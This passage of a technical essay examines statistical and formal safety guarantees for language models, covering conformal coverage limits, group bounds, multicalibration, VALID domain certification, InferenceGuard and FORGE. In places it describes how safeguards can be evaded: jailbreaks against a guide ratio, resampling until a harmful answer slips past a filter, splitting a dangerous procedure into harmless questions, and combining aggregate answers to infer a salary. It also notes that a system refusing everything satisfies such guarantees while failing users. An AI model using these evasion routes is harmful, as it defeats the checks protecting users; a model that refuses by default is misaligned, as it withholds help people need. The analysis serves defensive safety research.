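Lack of evidence is a more serious obstacle for safety. Statisticians have studied this problem closely for conformal prediction, a method that adds a guaranteed margin of error to any model's predictions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower patients' blood pressure and wants to give a range that is right 95% of the time.

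In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the doctor fits a model to the records of some past patients and sets aside the records of the others, say 99 of them. The doctor then measures the model's error for each of those 99 patients, meaning how far its prediction was from the truth. If a new patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. The doctor therefore takes the 95th smallest of the 99 known errors and gives a range extending that far on either side of the prediction.

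This works for any model and any distribution of patients, though a poor model produces wide ranges. It requires only that the patients be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information.

The 95% is an average over patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. Conditional coverage would give each patient a 95% chance of a correct range, given that patient's own characteristics. A bound on average harm differs from a per-prompt bound in the same way.

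In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), conformal prediction met its overall coverage target of 90%, but coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men. It was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over, who had the highest risk of disease.

### Why no sample can cover every individual

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution of the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that guarantees conditional coverage without such assumptions must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every individual whose exact characteristics have probability zero. If the records include continuous measurements such as exact weight, this applies to almost everyone. No past patient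 was identical to the new one, and without further assumptions, the outcomes of slightly different patients provide no information about the new patient.

Prompts are strings of text, so a prompt can have positive probability and can turn up twice, but this helps only with common prompts. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random, and one prompt, x, makes up a millionth of what users send. The sample has about a 1% chance of including x. If one model is always harmless and another differs only in always answering x harmfully, the probability of any test result differs by at most one percentage point between them. Let q(x) be the probability of a harmful response to x. A procedure that gives a valid upper limit on q(x) with 95% confidence must give a limit of 100% for the second model at least 95% of the time, and so must give the same limit for the harmless model at least 94% of the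 time.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of the same form for predictions from incomplete records. Each group is made up of people with the same items missing, so ten items can produce 1,024 groups. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α in each group under any distribution, it must return the set of all possible outcomes with probability close to 1 − α or higher for a group that hardly appears in the data.

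Sending a chosen prompt to the model many times avoids this problem, but only for prompts that a tester has thought of.

### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues next consider a weaker guarantee, that coverage is at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A method can meet this guarantee by lowering its average error rate to αδ. If δ is 0.1 and α is 5%, the doctor uses ranges with 99.5% average coverage instead of 95%. Even if every error falls on the same tenth of patients, the error rate in that tenth is only 5%.

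Their main theorem states that no method does essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. Let L(1 − β) be the smallest average length of intervals with average coverage 1 − β, for someone who knows the true distribution. If individual characteristics have probability zero, the average length is at least the smallest value of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

for c between 0 and 1. Setting c = 1 gives the simple method. A smaller c corresponds to using even wider intervals most of the time and giving no range at all to the remaining patients, whom the method picks at random. If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, c = 1 is best. The intervals then have to be 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals for δ = 0.1, and 78% wider for δ = 0.01.

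The same reasoning gives a simple bound for safety. Suppose the average harm rate is at most ε and a group makes up a share δ of prompts. The group contributes δ times its own harm rate to the average, and no other group can contribute less than zero. Therefore

harm rate in the group ≤ ε/δ.

If the average harm rate is 1%, a group that makes up a tenth of prompts can have a harm rate of up to 10%, and a group that makes up a fiftieth can have up to 50%. Once δ is as small as ε, the bound reaches 100%, so any harm rate is possible. Model V, which always answers ten of its 1,000 prompts harmfully, reaches this limit because those ten prompts form a group with a share of 1% and a harm rate of 100%.

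Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, prove this inequality for AI agents that act by filling in fields, such as the recipient and the body of an email. An attacker who controls the recipient or the payment account can do far more damage than one who influences the body. These more sensitive fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate permits a rate of about 8% among them. In one test, a method with a 10% limit on average violations kept the overall rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked sensitive field.

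A better analysis of the same test results would not improve the bound. As noted earlier, testing each randomly drawn prompt once can't distinguish V from model U. The most dangerous tenth of prompts has a harm rate of 10% under V and 1% under U. Any valid bound for V must be at least 10%, and U gets the same bound because it produces the same test results.

### Assumptions that would help

Barber and colleagues note that conditional coverage becomes possible in the limit of large samples if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly from one individual to the next. The doctor can then learn about a new patient from similar ones. For language models, the Lipschitz condition on q(x) is a smoothness assumption of this kind.

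But a random test can't establish that a model is smooth. A model that fails on a single rare prompt, as in the one-in-a-million example, may violate the condition badly and still pass the test. Evidence for smoothness has to come from elsewhere, such as an analysis of the model itself.

Zaffran and colleagues show that two plausible assumptions are each too weak alone to allow useful predictions for every pattern of missing items. One is that items go missing purely at random. The other is that the pattern of missing items carries no information about the outcome beyond what the complete record contains. Together, they make such predictions possible, because the method can then learn about a rare pattern by hiding items in more complete records.

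### Choosing the groups in advance

A developer who doesn't want to rely on smoothness can restrict the guarantee to particular groups. The simplest way is to divide the population into non-overlapping groups and calibrate each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. In the cardiovascular study, this restored coverage to 90% in every sex and age group.

Separate calibration had drawbacks for both the oldest and the youngest groups. In the oldest group, it raised the share of cases referred to a clinician from 59% to 71%. The youngest group had been getting more coverage than the target, and separate calibration lowered it by giving 9.5% of these people an empty answer, one that ruled out every outcome. Leaving the youngest group with the original calibration worked better under every weighting of harms and benefits that the researchers examined. A safety guarantee also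 sets only a minimum, so there is no reason to reduce the protection of a group that already has more than the guarantee requires.

Separate calibration also requires enough cases in each group. For 95% coverage with n calibration cases, the method ranks the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 18 cases that rank is 19, so there is no such error and the range has to be infinite. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar limit in predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease. Its repair raised coverage to the target for the high-risk groups it studied, except the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, and some rare combinations.

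Rahman and colleagues had the same difficulty with fields that contain passwords and other credentials. Each calibration sample had at most 22 of these fields, but guaranteeing a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300, so they pooled credentials with other sensitive fields. The resulting guarantee covers the average over the pool. For credentials alone, the bound is again ε/δ, where δ is now their share of the pool.

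### Harm hidden in combinations of groups

Protecting each of several groups doesn't protect their combinations. Suppose prompts are in English or Swahili and concern medicine or law, with all four combinations equally common. A model has a 2% harm rate on medical questions in Swahili and legal questions in English, and a 0% rate on the other two combinations. The harm rate is then 1% for each language and each topic, so comparing languages or topics separately shows no difference. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering". It is related to the subset targeting that Dwork and colleagues describe, but it can arise without anyone intending it.

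Checking pairs of attributes isn't always enough either. Suppose prompts have ten yes-or-no attributes and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. A model has a 2% harm rate when an odd number of the attributes are present and is harmless otherwise. This pattern shows up only when all ten attributes are checked together, because any group defined by nine or fewer has a harm rate of exactly 1%. Within such a group, the remaining attributes are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

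One remedy is to promise a limit on the harm rate for every group that these attributes can define. Each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 groups, most of which overlap with many others. The number of prompts needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For one group, 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 1%. For 95% confidence in all 59,049 limits at once, the tester can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, and each group then needs 1,392 prompts with no harmful response.

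Small groups are the main reason testing takes so many prompts. A group defined by all ten attributes makes up 1/1,024 of the prompts, so a tester needs about 1.4 million prompts to have 1,392 in each of these groups. Dropping the smallest groups from the guarantee would reduce this number, but the harm in the example is visible only in those groups.

### How complex a family of groups can be

There can be infinitely many groups, as in the families Barber and colleagues consider, such as "all patients within some distance of some point". The relevant measure of such a family is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of points for which every subset can be picked out by some group, meaning that the group contains the points in that subset and none of the others in the set.

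For example, the family of all age ranges has a VC dimension of 2. For any two people of different ages, there is a range that includes both, a range that includes neither, and a range that includes each one alone, but with three people, no range includes the youngest and the oldest without the one in between. A finite family of K groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K, because separating m points in every possible way takes at least 2^m groups. The 59,049 groups above therefore have a VC dimension of at most 15.

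Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to such families. For each new person, the method computes a margin of error for each of the family's groups that contains the person and has enough calibration cases, then uses the largest. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every group of the family with a share of at least δ, however complex the family is. But a complex family can make the intervals too wide to be useful.

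With n calibration cases, the intervals are nearly as narrow as this type of method allows if the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)², up to an unspecified constant. For δ = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, this expression is about 12. At the other extreme, a family that can separate almost any 2n + 2 points in every way is as hard to cover as all groups, at least if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. Simply requiring an average error rate of αδ is then essentially the best available method.

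This matters for prompts because developers often represent text as long lists of numbers and treat nearby lists as similar. The family of all balls in d-dimensional space has VC dimension d + 1. If each prompt were represented by 1,000 numbers and the tester had fewer than 500 examples, a guarantee for every ball of similar prompts would be no easier to establish than a guarantee for every possible group. A guarantee based on ten well-chosen attributes requires far less data, but it covers only failures that those attributes can describe.

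Even with enough data, finding the worst group may take too much computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking fairness across a rich family of groups is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem for which no efficient general method is known. They proposed searching with ordinary learning algorithms, which often work in practice. These algorithms can miss a bad group, so a search that finds none is evidence of safety but doesn't prove it.

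### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) proposed a related guarantee for predicted probabilities, called multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated if its predictions are approximately calibrated within every group in a large family of groups, which may overlap.

Suppose a guardrail predicts a 5% chance of harm for each of 1,000 prompts, half in English and half in Swahili, and 50 of the responses turn out harmful. The guardrail is calibrated overall. But if 45 of the harmful responses were in Swahili, the rates were 9% in Swahili and 1% in English, so the guardrail isn't multicalibrated for a family of groups that includes the two languages. To be multicalibrated, it would have to give the Swahili prompts higher scores than the English ones.

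With multicalibration, a threshold on predicted harm can limit the harm rate in each group the calibration covers. If the system releases only responses with a predicted harm of at most 1%, and the predictions are exactly calibrated within a group, the harm rate among the responses released to that group is at most 1%. This follows from averaging over the scores at or below the threshold. With approximate calibration, the limit is slightly higher. Multicalibration doesn't make the model itself safer, since a model can be very harmful and have a guardrail that predicts this correctly.

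The guardrail might still block harmless responses more often for Swahili speakers. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if harm is more common in Swahili and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores must have different averages in the two languages for harmful cases, harmless cases or both. A developer who wants the same limit on harm in every group may have to accept the extra blocking.

### Group guarantees for language models

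Conformal methods for language models mostly concern false statements. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, on which much of this work builds, splits a response into separate claims, scores each claim for reliability and deletes those below a threshold. It chooses the threshold from labeled examples so that, with probability 1 − α, no false claim remains. The probability is an average over prompts.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) replace the single threshold with one that depends on which groups a prompt belongs to. They fit this threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. For any finite set of groups, overlapping or not, the probability that no false claim remains is exactly 1 − α within each group, averaged over possible calibration samples. They randomize the threshold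 slightly to make this probability exact.

They tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims per biography. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how many views a person's page received. The new method met its target at every level of popularity by deleting more claims about obscure people, about whom the model was less reliable.

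Deleting claims to meet a guarantee can remove most of a response. On medical questions with a 90% target, filtering with a standard reliability score kept 24% of the claims on average, and filtering with a score that Cherian and colleagues trained for this task kept 39%. They therefore also developed a version that lowers the target for each prompt until about 70% of the claims remain, and shows the user the resulting probability, which ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee required deleting almost none of it.

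The stated probabilities are calibrated within groups, in a sense close to multicalibration. A user can trust the 63%, but a medical answer still has a 37% chance of containing a false claim. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider such adjustable targets unsuitable for high-stakes uses. They keep the target fixed, calibrate each group separately and combine reliability scores from three language models.

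The table shows how often all the remaining claims were true when the target was 80%. The questions are medical, and the groups differ in their risk of false claims. The researchers also ran the method of Cherian and colleagues with a fixed target.

| Group | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Low risk | 84% | 83% | 79% |
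| Medium risk | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| High risk | 73% | 78% | 80% |

All three methods met the target on average, but the single threshold missed it by seven points in the high-risk group. In that group, the methods kept 6%, 43% and 64% of the claims, from left to right. The new method kept more claims partly because three models judge reliability better than one, so separate calibration doesn't account for the whole difference. Stricter targets still mean discarding many claims. At 95%, the new method kept 30% of the claims on medical questions, 13% in biographies and 10% on a set of questions from experts.

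*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) found the same pattern in biographies written by two other models. Standard conformal methods met their targets overall but not in every subgroup, and versions designed for many overlapping groups had smaller errors.

Some methods avoid fixed groups by letting the threshold vary continuously with the prompt. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) sample several answers to a question and return a set that should contain at least one correct answer. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 95% target, a single threshold produced sets containing a correct answer for 95.1% of problems overall, but only 79.9% in the worst of five groups based on estimated difficulty. Their method achieved 94.8% overall and 88.5% in the worst group,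 with sets about half as large.

Coverage in the worst group was still well below 95%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage for weighted averages over prompts. In this experiment, the weights had to be quadratic functions of estimated difficulty, and no such function picks out exactly one of the five groups, so the guarantee didn't apply to each group separately. Using the learned threshold without the conformal correction also gave 88.5% coverage in the worst group, though with larger sets. Most of the improvement for hard questions therefore came from predicting difficulty.

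### Withholding answers and guaranteeing safety

Better statistics can't remove the need to withhold some answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Suppose a model's error rate is μ, the target is a lower rate α, and the system withholds a share w of its answers. The released answers contribute at most α(1 − w) to the original error rate, and the withheld ones at most w. So μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, which gives

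w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If a model makes errors on 24% of its outputs, a system must withhold at least 15.6% of all outputs to reduce the error rate among the rest to 10%. This minimum is enough only if every withheld output is wrong, so in practice the system has to withhold more.

The same calculation applies within each group. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on English questions, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and a 40% error rate on Swahili questions, which make up the rest. Its average error rate is 8.5%, so it can meet a 10% target for the average without withholding any answers. It would have to withhold at least a third of its Swahili answers to meet a 10% target for each language. Swahili speakers would then get the promised reliability, but a smaller share of their questions would be answered than of English speakers' questions until someone improves the model.

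Much of this could apply to harmful content as well as false claims. The theorem of Cherian and colleagues covers any measure of loss that is zero for an empty response and never rises when the filter deletes a claim, and they mention toxicity as an example. Some harms don't meet the second condition. For example, deleting the warning "never take this with alcohol" from an answer about a drug can make the answer more dangerous.

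*C-SafeGen* applies conformal methods directly to safety, but its certificate limits only the average risk over prompts, as scored by a guardrail model. If the measured risk were zero on each of 1,000 calibration prompts, its formula would give an upper limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence. By the ε/δ bound, the risk could still be 3% in a group that makes up a tenth of the prompts, and 30% in a group that makes up a hundredth. The certificate sets no limit on the risk for a group that makes up 0.3% of the prompts or less.

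## Guarantees for single outputs, what they require and what they leave out

Test results from a sample can't bound the harm on a prompt that rarely appears in the sample, so they can't provide a guarantee for every output. Such a guarantee requires a defined set of inputs and a harm test that a computer can apply to any output. It also requires either a proof that no input in the set leads to an output that fails the test, or a check that stops such outputs before they reach a user. Software engineers have met these requirements for some properties of ordinary programs.

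### Exact properties of software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests. For each test, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that programmers wrote into the code).

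No amount of testing could cover the more than 2^500,000,000 inputs of that size. A proof can cover them all because it is based on the program's instructions rather than a sample of its results. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

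People do need to read the statement that Claude proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof shows only that its model meets its specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they would not cover a machine that behaves differently. Some important properties are also hard to write down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the implicit rules for how a program should work, which automated tools rarely detect. For example, a banking program can show one customer another customer's statements without crashing.

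Harmfulness in text is more like these implicit rules than like a crash, so researchers who want guarantees for single outputs replace it with something a computer can calculate.

### A limit for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, replace "harmful" with "off topic". A health service, for instance, might want its chatbot to discuss only health, even if a user tries a jailbreak. Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model, L, is a capable general one. The guide, G, is a small model that has learned only from text in the permitted domain, and it never sees the user's prompt. L proposes a response y to the prompt x, and the system releases the response only if

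L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where L(y | x) and G(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the response, N is its length in tokens, and k is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise L proposes another response. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

The theorem states that, for every prompt x,

probability that the system returns y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The proof has two cases. If y breaks the condition, the system never releases it. If y meets the condition, L proposes it on any one attempt with probability L(y | x), which is then at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With T attempts, the probability is at most T times as large. The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so no jailbreak can raise it.

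Suppose L gives each token of a ten-token response a probability of 0.1, and k = 2, so that the ratio of L's probability to the guide's may be at most 4 per token. If the response is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the system releases the response. If the response is off topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the system rejects it. The system would still reject the off-topic response if a jailbreak made L certain to produce it, because the ratio would be even higher. An attacker's best prompt keeps the ratio just under 4, and even then each attempt yields the response with a probability of at most (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 10^−14. The ratio version of individual fairness from Dwork and colleagues is also strict about rare outcomes, because it too limits a ratio of probabilities.

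Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic responses. For 95% of the off-topic test responses, the limit was then below 10^−10, whatever the prompt. In the medical test, they also calculated the effect of requiring a limit of at most 10^−5 for every off-topic response in the test set. The system then rejected about 15% of on-topic responses, and its score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a required limit of 10^−10, the score was 47.7%.

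Each limit applies to one exact response, but off-topic advice can be worded in a vast number of ways. In the paper's example, a company handles ten requests per second and can tolerate a response from a forbidden set about once a year. The paper recommends a limit of about 10^−9. This is strict enough for a single response, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, but a set of 1,000 forbidden responses could produce up to 315 a year on average.

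Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all forbidden responses is impractical. For forbidden responses of N tokens, the sum is T · 2^(kN) times the guide's total probability of producing any of them. With k = 2, T = 1 and N = 100, the guide's probability would have to be below about 6 × 10^−63 to keep the system's below 1%, and no test could confirm such a small number. The method therefore doesn't bound the total probability of off-topic answers to a given prompt, although its limit on each individual response holds for every prompt.

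### Choosing each response within a safety budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that aims to make each response safe by controlling how the model chooses its words. The method gives every response a safety budget. As the model writes, a cost model scores the text so far, and the method subtracts these scores from the budget. A response that uses up its budget gets an infinite penalty, and any other response gets a penalty based on how unhelpful it is. The method aims to minimize the average penalty.

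If some way of choosing tokens achieves the minimum, and the minimum is finite, then by the theorem its responses stay within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This is because, as with RePO when its penalty weight has no cap, any positive probability of going over the budget would make the average infinite.

The theorem requires that costs are never negative and that the method finds the true minimum. In practice, InferenceGuard searches for a good response with no assurance of finding the best one, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It samples, for example, 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A small network called a critic predicts whether each continuation can finish within the budget. If no continuation looks safe after two rounds of sampling, the search continues with the ones it has, and at the end it returns the best response it found,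 even if it is over the budget. Returning a harmless refusal instead would fix this, as with the image system of Lee and colleagues.

The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The table compares the method with two alternatives. "Best of 500" samples 500 complete responses and picks one based on both its reward and its cost. "Cost-guided" uses the cost model to choose one token at a time.

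| Model and method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe responses | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, unmodified | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, best of 500 | 5.51 | −1.44 | 54.0% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B, cost-guided | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, unmodified | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, cost-guided | 0.01 | −3.27 | 98.4% | 90 |
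| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

On Alpaca-7B, best of 500 had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard, but far fewer of its responses were safe. On Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard kept every response within the budget. If that result covers one response to each of the 3,400 test prompts, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper limit of 0.11% on the average rate of unsafe responses, with 95% confidence. This is a bound on the average rate, whereas the theorem is about every response.

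The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the 100% figure may overstate how many responses a person would consider safe. The negative averages in the table show that this cost model gives some text a negative cost, contrary to the theorem's assumption. This could allow safety compensation inside a single response. A passage with a cost of −5 could offset a later one with a cost of 12, because their total of 7 is within the budget of 10. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee extends to jailbreaks.

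### Repairing a network at chosen inputs

Developers who already know which inputs cause trouble can try to change the network so that it provably behaves well on them. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people. For each person in a repair set, the repaired network must give the same decision to all records that differ from that person's in protected attributes such as gender or age but are otherwise identical, or nearly so. This does not require a complete fairness metric, but someone still has to choose the protected attributes and how much the others may vary.

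Testing every similar record may be impossible, so the method calculates a range that must contain the network's output for all of them. In an example from the paper, the protected attribute x₁ can be anything from 0 to 8, and x₂ anything from −1 to 1. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), output = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂,

and it accepts a person whose output is at least zero. Someone at (4, 0) gets 0.2 and passes, while a similar person at (8, 1) gets −0.6 and fails. Since h₁ and h₂ must each be between 0 and 14, the output must be between −1.8 and 1. Adding 1.8 to every output would therefore guarantee that everyone in this set passes. In fact 0.6 would be enough, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 14 for the same person. Loose ranges lead to larger changes than necessary, so Ma and colleagues use more precise ones.

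ProF first retrains the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar internal values. It then solves an optimization problem for a change to the last layer that makes their decisions provably equal. The proof covers untested records, but only those similar to people in the repair set. For everyone else the evidence is experimental. The paper's introduction reports that unfairness fell by an average of 95.93% on the full datasets, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method, although the abstract gives 95.93% as a maximum. The guarantee also only compares decisions with each other, so in the example, adding 1.8 satisfies it by accepting everyone in the set, qualified or not.

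*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts provable repair to language models, for which a prompt has no single correct response. The model continues a prompt by always choosing the most likely token, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the text after each token. When the score first exceeds 0.1, FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one most responsible. It tries the 30 most likely tokens in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable. It then looks for a small change to the model's final layer that ranks the most likely acceptable token above the leading toxic ones.

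The model ranks tokens by multiplying the final layer's weights by its internal state, h, which the change doesn't affect. FORGE requires that

(w_safe − w_toxic) · h ≥ 0.1,

where w_safe and w_toxic are the weights for the two tokens. This condition is linear in the weights, so a solver can satisfy it exactly. Similar conditions protect earlier repairs and a set of neutral texts. After each change, FORGE generates the continuation again and undoes the change if its toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

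Each repair gets a certificate under these conditions, but the certificates guarantee little about the final text. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so a lead of 0.1 makes the safe token only about 10% more likely than the toxic one. The safe token ranks higher, but a model that samples tokens at random could still choose the toxic one nearly as often. The toxicity check only limits the increase at each step and doesn't require a final score below 0.1. Over the 15 repairs allowed per prompt, the permitted increases could add up to 0.3.

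Hsu and colleagues judged success by group averages, on 1,886 other prompts that mention people by gender or sex. They calculated each group's average toxicity, then added up the differences between these averages and the overall average. This bias score fell by between 70% and 99.5% on five small open-weight models, and average toxicity fell by between 70% and 94%. A version of FORGE that edits middle layers and gives no certificates for individual tokens reduced bias more than the certified version on three of the five models. On Llama-3.2-1B, the reductions were 99.5% without certificates and 80.0% with them. The certificates therefore do not cause the improvement in the averages. They also cover very few prompts. On GPT-2, only 9 of the 42 repair prompts needed a change according to the main text, though the appendix counts 36 to 40 prompts per model as taking part.

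### When the harm test is wrong

All of these guarantees can hold even when an output is harmful. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The guide doesn't receive the question, and that is a normal answer about tax returns, so the system may release it. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, which would let the guide detect that the answer is about showering. But the guide may also be unable to distinguish a statement from its opposite, and a medical chatbot's answer is still on topic if it recommends a fatal dose.

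An enforced check guarantees that every released response passes the test, but how many of those responses are harmful depends on how often the test makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful, and the test catches 95% of them without ever rejecting a safe one. Of every 1,000 responses, the system blocks 95 and releases 905, of which five, or 0.55%, are harmful. The 95% figure is an average measured on a sample, so any guarantee about harm is also about an average, even though every released response passes the test.

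Repeated attempts can make a harmful response much more likely to get past a safety test. Suppose that, for one dangerous prompt, 999 out of 1,000 possible responses are harmful and the test misses each harmful one with probability 5%, independently of the others. If the system tries once and then refuses, the user gets a harmful response about 5% of the time. If it tries up to 100 times until something passes, the user gets one about 97.5% of the time, because nearly all the responses that pass are harmful ones the test missed. Methods that search through many candidates therefore need a more accurate test than a simple filter does. Similarly, AI models that learn to write verified programs can satisfy a weak specification without doing the intended task.

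Defenders of these methods can reply that a guarantee at least reduces what people have to trust. With a machine-checked proof, people have to trust only the checker, the specification and the model of the machine, not the author. Tolmach and Klaus note that stating a specification also forces people to reason explicitly about their assumptions, which is an effective way to find bugs. Emde and colleagues argue that an attacker might get the main model to include odd strings that the guide rates as likely, but a guide trained on no text about bomb-making is very unlikely to give a high probability to correct instructions for making a bomb.

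Developers can also choose a narrower test that makes no mistakes. For example, a filter can check every response against a list of a million leaked email addresses and guarantee that none of them appears verbatim. An address with "at" written out as a word would still get through, so the guarantee covers only one form of the harm.

### Refusals and useless answers

A system that refuses every request satisfies most safety guarantees, just as a program that exits immediately never crashes. With a low enough k, for example, VALID rejects everything, so its limit holds trivially.

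Less extreme versions of this appear in the experiments. The cost-guided method in the table raised the share of safe responses from Beaver-7B-v3 to 98.4%, but its average reward fell almost to zero, and many of the sample responses that Ji and colleagues print are broken sentences. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on a few dozen prompts reduced bias by 84% to 97%, but largely because the models could no longer write properly. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 407% to 29,620%.

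For software, the solution is to specify what a program should do as well as what it shouldn't. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. A program that does nothing would fail that specification. Nobody has a comparable specification of a helpful answer, so researchers measure helpfulness separately. In their PubMedQA scores, Emde and colleagues count a question only if the main model chooses the right option and the system would release the correct written answer, so a system that refused everything would score zero. InferenceGuard's results also address the objection, because its average reward was higher than the unmodified model's for both models tested. However, the reward model used to measure this had also guided the search.

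Defenders could add that refusing is often the right response when a system can't establish that an answer is safe, but this depends on what the user needs. Someone who asks what to do about a suspected overdose may come to harm if the system refuses, and a test that scores every refusal as zero harm can't detect this.

### Safe answers that add up to harm

Even with a perfect test, a guarantee for single outputs can miss harm that comes from several outputs together. Suppose a company's chatbot may reveal average salaries but not individual ones. A user asks for the average over all 100 employees and gets $50,000, then asks for the average over everyone except Ana and gets $49,900. Neither answer reveals anyone's salary, but the user can combine them to work out that Ana earns 100 × $50,000 − 99 × $49,900 = $59,900. Similarly, someone could split a dangerous procedure into ten questions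 whose answers are each harmless on their own.

One reply is to apply the harm test to the whole conversation. A prompt can include everything the user and the model have written so far, so a per-prompt bound can in principle cover the second question about salaries given the answer to the first. The test would then have to recognize harmful combinations of answers, which is harder than judging one answer. A user could also still ask the two questions from different accounts.

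Differential privacy handles this type of harm more systematically by limiting the total across all answers. If changing one person's record can change the probability of any single answer by a factor of at most e^ε, it can change the probability of n answers together by a factor of at most e^(nε). The operator can set a budget for the total and stop answering when it runs out. InferenceGuard's budget works similarly within one response, and a developer could carry it over from one response to the next. But this would work only if harm accumulated in the same way as the costs, and the two salary averages might each have a cost of zero.

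Some harms appear only across many conversations. Suppose a chatbot answers questions from a million undecided voters about two candidates. Every answer is accurate, but 90% of them mention a strength of the first candidate and only 10% mention a strength of the second. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so no test of single answers can find the problem, just as one applicant's rejection cannot prove a breach of statistical parity. To prevent it, the developer has to limit a statistic computed over many answers, such as the difference between the two percentages.

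## What a measured harm rate promises after deployment

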